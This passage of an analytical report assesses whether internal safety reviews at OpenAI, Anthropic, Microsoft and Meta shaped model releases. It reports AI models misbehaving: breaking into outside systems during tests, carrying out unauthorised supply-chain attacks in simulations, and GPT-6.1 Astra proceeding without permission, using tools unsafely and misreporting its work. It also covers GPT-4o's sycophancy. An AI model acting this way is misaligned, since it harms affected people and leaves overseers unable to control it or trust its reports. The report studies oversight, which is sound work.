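The evidence OpenAI later published left room for argument about the rating. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its defences in place. Both of OpenAI's definitions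 of Critical capability involve hardened targets, so a company trying to avoid its own rule could have cited this finding to justify the lower rating. OpenAI published the finding in the system card and chose the higher rating.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its concern. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak cyber defence programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the delay lasted a number of weeks. The company hadn't announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't measure the delay more exactly or tell how much of it was due to the breach and how much to the rating.

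The limits on access are easier to measure. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates an attack) under its default safeguards, and 92% with the extra access OpenAI gives vetted defenders. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were similar, at 5% and 90%, so OpenAI was mostly extending an existing restriction to a much more capable model. OpenAI had also made Astra harder to trick, and it refused 91.5% of a set of disguised cyberattack requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

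It is less certain whether the extra weeks made Astra's own behaviour safer. In tests modelled on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while OpenAI found that Astra never did. But Mint reported that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

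Several outside pressures could also explain why OpenAI slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the White House was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and that OpenAI voluntarily told it about the delay. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) says members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argues that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff influenced the decision through their ability to leave, not through any formal review.

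The same article noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Those plans are a weak explanation because they could explain any decision. Investors dislike both delays and companies whose models have just broken into another company's systems.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to advertise the rating. Forlini reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A model too dangerous for general use is attractive to a bank that wants the best defences available. But this motive doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted weeks of delay, or safeguards that it says will sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

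The Critical rating therefore probably caused some of the delay and some of the new safeguards. It is hard to say how much, because the breach would have slowed Astra down anyway.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, but in tests it sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

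The company abandoned the release. It planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it did not lose its whole investment. All three of these articles draw on one Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful. Florida's attorney general had sued it in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee had also scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that same week. But OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to release the product, since Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day.

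The lawsuit and the hearing explain why OpenAI announced the cancellation better than they explain why it cancelled. The company could have let October pass without mentioning the test results. Announcing the cancellation in the week of the hearing made OpenAI look responsible, and it may have chosen the timing for that reason. But any protection it gained came with a real change in conduct, so it wouldn't count as cover.

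The possibility that the model wasn't good enough to sell is harder to dismiss. Someone who gives a coding agent a long task needs a truthful account of what it did, so the failures that worried the safety team were also product defects. A product manager with no interest in AI risk might have made the same decision. But customers for such agents want greater persistence, and Jain described the decision as a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. On the available evidence, the safety tests were probably the deciding factor.

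Jain's role shows that the safety team supplied the finding, but the reports don't identify who made the decision. OpenAI has described the decision process for only one step in the sequence, the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, it says that an internal report on safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the judgment of "OpenAI leadership" that the safeguards were sufficient. No public document shows the advisory group recommending a delay or the board's committee imposing one.

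### Anthropic's safeguards and delays

Anthropic's first important case, the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, involved stricter safeguards but no delay. The company applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the first time, including filters that check conversations as they happen and tighter security against theft of the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, had the authority to make this decision.

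The rival explanations are weak here. Anthropic had no public breach to answer for, and it was ready to launch the model, which came out the same day. It accepted the expense of running the filters, and that they would wrongly block some legitimate questions, because of a threshold it had set in advance. Staff had the safeguards ready in time, so the worrying finding changed the product without delaying the launch.

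Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. It withheld the full model from general release and released a safer version in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The release came before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have been the reason. Commercial motives are harder to rule out, since selective access can make a product more valuable to those who get it. Penn didn't say in her remark who imposed the limits.

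In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Its own models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet. By early September, Anthropic had announced temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

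Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

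Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is presumably this small in part because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

The estimate measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, but a delay can also help through what the company does with the time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in August, arguing that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the benefit could be far greater than that of delaying dangerous capabilities by three days. If it uses them for improvements it would have made anyway, the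 three-day delay may be most of the benefit.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, it rules out the most obvious rival explanation, but others remain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its leaders had been publicly calling for a slower pace for months, so continuing at full speed would have been embarrassing. The training run might also have been behind schedule for technical reasons. The pause in general releases is better evidence that the company gave something up for safety, because it has no end date and holds back products that could earn money.

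### Microsoft's counts

Microsoft staff must submit an AI project to the company's Sensitive Uses programme for review if the project could affect people's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, nearly 300 of them in 2023.

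These figures indicate that the programme is busy, but not how often it changes a project, because Microsoft doesn't divide the total into approvals, changes and refusals. If the board refused one project in a hundred, it would have turned down about nine of the 900, and the chance of it refusing none would be roughly one in 8,000. A record of no refusals would therefore be strong evidence that the programme almost never refuses a project, which it wouldn't be if the board had reviewed only a handful of models.

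Microsoft has publicly described at least one refusal. In April 2019, Reuters reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, had spoken of turning down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said the company refused because the software would lead police to stop innocent women and members of minorities more often. The refusal cost Microsoft a sale, but selling facial recognition to police was already drawing heavy criticism. Smith described the refusal as the company's decision and didn't credit a particular review. It also concerned one customer's use of a product and didn't keep any model off the market.

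### Which cases hold up

Two cases are the hardest to attribute to anything other than internal review. Anthropic applied the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under a threshold it had set beforehand, without pressure from a scandal. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after specific and unflattering test results, even though it lost a launch at a bad moment. The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra is the next strongest case, since it very likely led to tighter safeguards even if the breach accounts for much of the delay. The two-week pause is poor evidence for internal review, because almost any company would have had to stop some work after such a break-in.

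Most of the remaining doubts are about dates and names, which the companies could clear up with documents they probably already have.

| Case | Main rival explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | The public breach | Minutes of the Safety and Security Committee from July and August 2026 |
| Delay of GPT-6 Astra | The same breach | The release schedule as it stood before 6 August, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
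| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | A product not ready for customers; the Florida lawsuit | The dated test report, with the product team's own view on whether to launch |
| Restricted release of Mythos | The commercial value of selective access | The internal case for the restrictions, with its author and date |
| Anthropic's November delays | The planned share offering; a late training run | The training schedule before the delay, and any advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
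| Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews | A programme that approves nearly everything | Yearly numbers of refusals and required changes |

It would be especially useful to know whether the product team wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. If it did and the safety team prevented the launch, the case would be about the strongest possible evidence for internal review. If both teams wanted to wait, the safety tests may have made little difference. OpenAI has no obvious reason to publish a disagreement between the teams, but one might become public through the Florida lawsuit.

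## When has internal review been bypassed, overruled or weakened?

A different lawsuit has already made one internal disagreement at OpenAI public. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable goals. In recorded testimony played in court in Oakland, California, on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, spoke about a model that had almost not gone through its safety review.

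### Going around the board

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board to examine new models before release. Murati testified that Sam Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model for release without the board's review. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then in charge of legal affairs, whose account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the board reviewed the model. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

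Murati gave this account under oath, and she had checked Altman's claim with a third person at the time. But it is one side of a conversation from 2023. Murati now runs a competing company, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility. However, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. Altman doesn't appear to have answered her claim about the safety board in public. He may have misunderstood the lawyers rather than lied, but that would have been just as dangerous for the review.

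The board could only review models that someone sent to it, and whether it saw this one depended on a conversation between two executives. The review went ahead because Murati doubted what she had heard and asked someone else. A less suspicious or more hurried executive could have launched the model in good faith without a review.

Murati's story is often confused with an earlier one, in which a model did reach users without the board's approval. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. When The New York Times asked about this in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model. It then confirmed that they had, and said that the tests were small and that the board had approved them afterwards.

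Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, raised the India test when she testified in the Musk trial. She thought the model posed little risk, but objected to the missed review. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), the test was also one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. Even if true, this comparison doesn't show whether the review board worked.

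The India test is stronger evidence of a bypass than Murati's testimony, because Microsoft admitted it and the review came too late. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's management, since Microsoft ran the test. In both cases the board had formal authority but lacked the control over access to the model that it needed to enforce it. If engineers can't give users access to a model until the board has recorded its approval, a mistaken executive or an impatient partner can't easily skip the review.

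### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

A model can also go through every step of a review and be released even though some people who examined it had doubts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

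Before launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the test scores and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had liked it.

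The company finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

OpenAI overrode a vague warning from its testers because of evidence that looked more solid than it was. This falls short of overruling a review board, since the testers had no veto and OpenAI doesn't report that any of them asked it to hold the update back. Users' approval is a poor test for flattery, because a flattering model will tend to win approval. The good ratings and the testers' unease may have been reactions to the same change.

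The gap in the formal tests was harder to excuse, because OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. The company followed its procedure, but the procedure didn't measure the harm, an example of what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an outside analysis, concluded from the missing tests and the testers' doubts that OpenAI had released the update too soon.

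After a launch went wrong in 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the user data look good. There is some sign that it kept this promise. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited failures of this kind, including the model misreporting what it had done. The 2025 launch may therefore have made the later review stronger.

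### The dispute over adult mode

The warnings about ChatGPT's "adult mode" were specific and came early. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would let verified adults use the chatbot for erotica, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". The company first planned to launch the feature in December.

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, eight outside researchers and experts it had chosen itself, about its planned adult mode. All eight objected, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026), which relays a report in The Wall Street Journal. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had already told the council it intended to proceed. The company kept working on the feature, whose original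 release date was before the January briefing.

The council's worry about minors had a measurable basis. At one point OpenAI's age-prediction system was classifying about 12% of underage users as adults. Roughly 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have misclassified about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. That is a reasonable defense of the system, but the council was advising on whether to launch a product that depended on it, and meeting the industry standard doesn't make 12 million errors acceptable.

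Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, had also opposed the plan. She reportedly doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content or keep minors away from adult material. OpenAI fired her in early January. The stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and denied that her departure was related to any issue she had raised, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that she had been on leave before the dismissal.

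The timing looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence because companies dismiss people for misconduct in the middle of policy disputes and also use misconduct as a pretext. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister objected to adult mode, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints, but none of this is public. In October 2026, three dismissed safety employees similarly accused OpenAI of punishing them for speaking out, and the company replied that they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

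Beiermeister's dismissal, whatever the reason for it, removed a senior opponent of adult mode in the same month that the council objected. Her colleagues could also have concluded that objecting would put their jobs at risk, even if that wasn't why she was dismissed. An outsider can't measure that effect, but a company that wants honest advice has reason to worry about it.

In March 2026, OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

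The council got the outcome it wanted, but its advice was probably not the main cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, some of whom asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) points out that OpenAI was cutting other projects too, and announced the end of its video app, Sora, that same week.

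In January, the council was nearly alone in having voted against the feature, and its unanimous advice didn't change OpenAI's plans. By March, investors and engineering problems were already pushing the company toward what the council had advised. The advisers may have contributed to the investors' worries, since their warning about suicidal users became public shortly before the reversal. If so, they influenced the decision partly through a leak to the press, which isn't a channel OpenAI gave them.

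### Rules that the reviewers approved

Meta's reviewers approved the rules for its chatbots without being bypassed or overruled. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what Meta's AI products could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules permitted a chatbot to flirt and roleplay romantically with children. They also permitted it to give false medical information and to help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people.

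Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Global News's version of the report. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, called such content "inconsistent with our policies" and said it should never have been allowed, The Decoder reported.

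Stone's answer raises a problem, because the approved document was itself Meta's policy on what chatbots could say. If it contradicted a more general policy on children, several departments approved the contradiction. They may have missed a few lines in a very long document. Each department may have checked only its own concern, with lawyers checking whether an answer was illegal and engineers checking whether a model could follow the rule. Or the reviewers may have read the passages and accepted them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and Meta hasn't said which is right.

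Giving these reviewers a veto would have changed nothing, since they didn't object. Having so many departments sign off may even have done harm, if each assumed that another had considered the risk to children. A review board needs members who will look for the worst behavior a document permits, and a reporter with a copy did this better than Meta's reviewers. Meta removed the passages soon after an outsider read them, which suggests that it didn't need them.

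Court documents from New Mexico describe a second, more familiar problem at Meta, in which staff did object. The state's attorney general sued the company over harm to children and obtained internal emails. Reuters reported in January 2026 that, according to the documents, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could switch the feature off, but that the AI division's leaders had resisted.

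The same emails show that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors, though his limits were looser than the safety staff wanted. *Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens* (Gairola, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that the documents give a "flawed and inaccurate picture". The state's lawyers chose which emails to put in the filing, and a fuller set might include good reasons for the decision. Even so, written warnings from the time are better evidence than later recollections, because the people who wrote them couldn't have known what would happen.

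### Teams that OpenAI dissolved

A company can also weaken review by closing the team that would have given advice, rather than rejecting the advice itself. Since 2024, OpenAI has closed or reorganized at least four teams that worked on safety or the company's mission. One was AGI Readiness, named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

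| Team | Its work | What happened | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, ten months after announcing it | It was integrating the work more deeply across its research |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and society were prepared for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 and moved its staff to other teams | It praised the team's leader and his plans for independent research |
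| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 and reassigned its six or seven members | A routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company |
| Preparedness | Measuring catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke it up at the end of July 2026 | It denies having disbanded the team |

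The table makes the four cases look more alike than they are. Mission Alignment didn't test models, so its closure probably had little direct effect on risk. AGI Readiness mostly gave advice, and *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that its economics group continued under the company's new chief economist. The loss of Superalignment was more serious, because the team did research that later reviews would have needed.

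Superalignment is also the clearest case of a broken promise about resources. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024, Fortune cited several people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI never published figures showing what the team received.

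The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would have been 4% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how much it would deliver each year, so the team could have been short of computing power in its first year without the company strictly breaking its word, since three years remained. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, which made it almost impossible for an outsider to check whether it had kept the promise.

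Teams that survive can also run short of time. Meyer relays a report that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of the original GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that the company hadn't cut corners. Nine days is too short to find a new kind of danger, build a test for it and fix the problem, though it may be enough to repeat familiar tests on a model similar to the last one.

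### Is it better to spread safety staff out?

OpenAI has defended several of these closures by arguing that safety work belongs throughout the company, and the GPT-4o update supports this argument. Researchers at OpenAI were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the launch process. If one of them had worked with the team adding thumbs-up ratings to the reward, they might have asked, while the change was still easy to undo, what the ratings would encourage. A separate team often sees a model only after the main design choices are fixed and the launch date is close.

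Spreading safety staff out also makes it harder for product teams to treat safety as someone else's job. TNW notes that many security organisations have made similar changes for this reason and called them an improvement.

The argument for a separate safety team is that a specialist inside a product team depends on that team's manager for work, bonuses and promotion, and shares its deadlines. Some specialists will therefore not raise objections they expect to lose. When specialists are spread across product teams, they are also more likely to miss problems that cross subjects, such as a model that is only moderately good at hacking and at evading monitors but is dangerous because it can do both.

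A separate team doesn't guarantee independence either. Superalignment had its own name, famous leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still depended on management for computing power. According to the New Mexico filing, safety staff at Meta gave clear warnings and were overruled. So a team's place on the organisation chart matters less than who sets its budget and pay, and whether it can take an objection to someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

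TNW and OpenAI describe the Preparedness team differently. TNW wrote that decisions about critical capabilities now sat with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product", whereas OpenAI says the leaders for each subject answer to Saachi Jain. If OpenAI is right, the specialists have moved closer to the engineers but still have a boss whose job is safety, and would keep much of the old team's independence. If TNW's description is more accurate, they have lost most of that independence. Both accounts could be partly true if the leaders report to Jain while the people who work for them answer to product managers.

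Events since July mostly support OpenAI's side. The company raised its concern about GPT-6 Astra a week or so after the reported break-up, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It would have been less likely to do either if its safety staff had lost influence. But the staff had inherited their tests and thresholds from the old arrangement, and the Hugging Face breach had made everyone at OpenAI unusually attentive. OpenAI's response to a worrying test result in a year without such a breach, with a competitor about to launch, would be better evidence.

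Frequent reorganisation can weaken internal review even if each new arrangement is sensible. Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic to run Preparedness at OpenAI in February 2026, held the job for about five months before moving to a narrower one on AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that OpenAI lost its heads of safety and ethics the same summer, and that Wired described a messy reorganisation of its alignment teams. A source in the Axios article called the wider run of executive departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. New leaders need time to learn which past warnings turned out to be right, and staff who have had three managers in a year may not know whom to tell about the next warning.

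### Promises that became looser

A review board that applies a company's safety framework is only as strict as that framework, which the company can rewrite. Some deletions don't weaken the framework, since companies learn which tests are useless. The changes that matter most are those that let a company go ahead where the older version would have made it stop.

OpenAI made such a change to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce that it is doing so. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

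The reasoning is that safeguards do less good when an attacker can use someone else's model. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 30%. Most attackers would switch to the competitor, so OpenAI's stricter filters would prevent little harm while still inconveniencing biologists. This argument is fair if the models are equivalent, but it fails if OpenAI's model is somewhat more capable or easier to use. OpenAI makes that comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay ahead of the competitor's also sets a low bar, since filters that stop 40% would meet it in this example.

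Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025. Its revised Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If several companies write such exceptions, the least careful could lower the standard for all the others, even though each can truthfully say it was only responding to another company.

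Anthropic made the largest change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment in its original form. According to TIME, Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

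Anthropic gave several reasons. It said the science of testing had left it unsure whether some models had crossed a threshold and that governments had been slow to act. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, such as securing a model against the best-resourced state hackers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. The company also accepted new duties, including regular risk reports and outside review of some of them.

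Kaplan's argument is strongest if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and a promise to pause was valuable because it would hold when pausing hurt the company. The new condition is also hard for an outsider to apply, because it depends on where Anthropic's leaders believe they stand in the race. The company can nearly always point to a rival that is ahead on some measure.

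Nine months later, in November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway, which is a good reason not to treat a looser promise as proof of looser conduct. But this pause was voluntary. Under the 2023 policy, an employee or journalist could have quoted a specific passage to argue that Anthropic was obliged to pause. Now the company can decide not to pause next time without breaking a rule.

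In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that handle the model, or can request it. Protecting a model from such employees is very hard, and the change didn't affect the misuse filters Anthropic added. The launch is one of the best cases in favour of internal review, but Anthropic met its threshold on time partly because it had made the requirement easier. This makes the launch better evidence that the policy produced new filters than that it would have held the model back if security hadn't been ready.

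## What do current and former staff say about their influence?

Some people at Anthropic presumably know whether the company eased its security standard for Claude Opus 4 because the old one was unworkable or because the launch was a week away. Outsiders rely on such people to learn what happens between a warning and a decision. Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed staff at technology companies, usually promising them anonymity. A smaller number of people at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken under their own names, many of them as they were leaving.

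### Persuasion without authority

Early studies looked at staff who worked on AI ethics, mostly on fairness, privacy and harmful content. In 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called these staff "ethics owners". They argued that faith in technical fixes, meritocracy and the market, which is common in technology companies, hindered ethics owners' work. In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues described more practical obstacles. Nobody was clearly accountable for decisions, and companies chose ethics projects haphazardly, in reaction to events.

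For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about how ethics staff get things done. Most were current or former ethics staff at companies with at least 6,000 employees. Engineers and product managers had generally welcomed the ethics staff but often didn't act on their advice. The ethics staff couldn't order changes, so they had to persuade people to make them. One of them, Dave (the names are pseudonyms), would find out who on a product team had the most influence before he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

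These tactics sometimes worked, but that depended on who was on the product team. Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team. He told the interviewer that the company was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies in 2023. They asked separately whether ethics staff could establish a practice and whether the practice changed products. Staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't interfere with what the product team wants. One applied scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think,"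 although the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The same scientist still thought it right that product managers made the final decision, since they also had to consider costs and benefits to users.

Ethics staff had the most influence when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect. Problems that fit neither description rarely got attention, and Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, because the model's safety failures were also product defects. The advisers who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode in January 2026 were worried about emotional dependence, which a company can easily mistake for customer loyalty, and their objection alone didn't change OpenAI's plans.

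### Late checks, helpful managers and personal risk

Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. By then, a serious objection meant rushed work or a missed deadline. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when they joined during the design stage, while a team could still change direction easily.

Late checks also affect what reviewers ask for. One of Ahlawat's interviewees had learned to recommend mainly fixes that a team could apply at the end, and spent less time on more demanding ones such as collecting new data. A company could then truthfully report that its product teams accept most of the reviewers' recommendations, because reviewers no longer make the ones that teams would reject.

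Ethics staff had no authority of their own, so they relied on sympathetic executives, who could find them money and staff or take their side when a product manager resisted a fix. This support could disappear quickly. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interview, and one said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". Reorganisations did similar damage on a smaller scale. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months, and each change broke up relationships that ethics staff had relied on to persuade people.

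Objecting could also hurt a person's career, because companies tied promotions to launches and to measures such as revenue or monthly users. Dave, who had started the ethics work at a previous employer, left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem close to a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, and he realised he had no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

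### What product managers say

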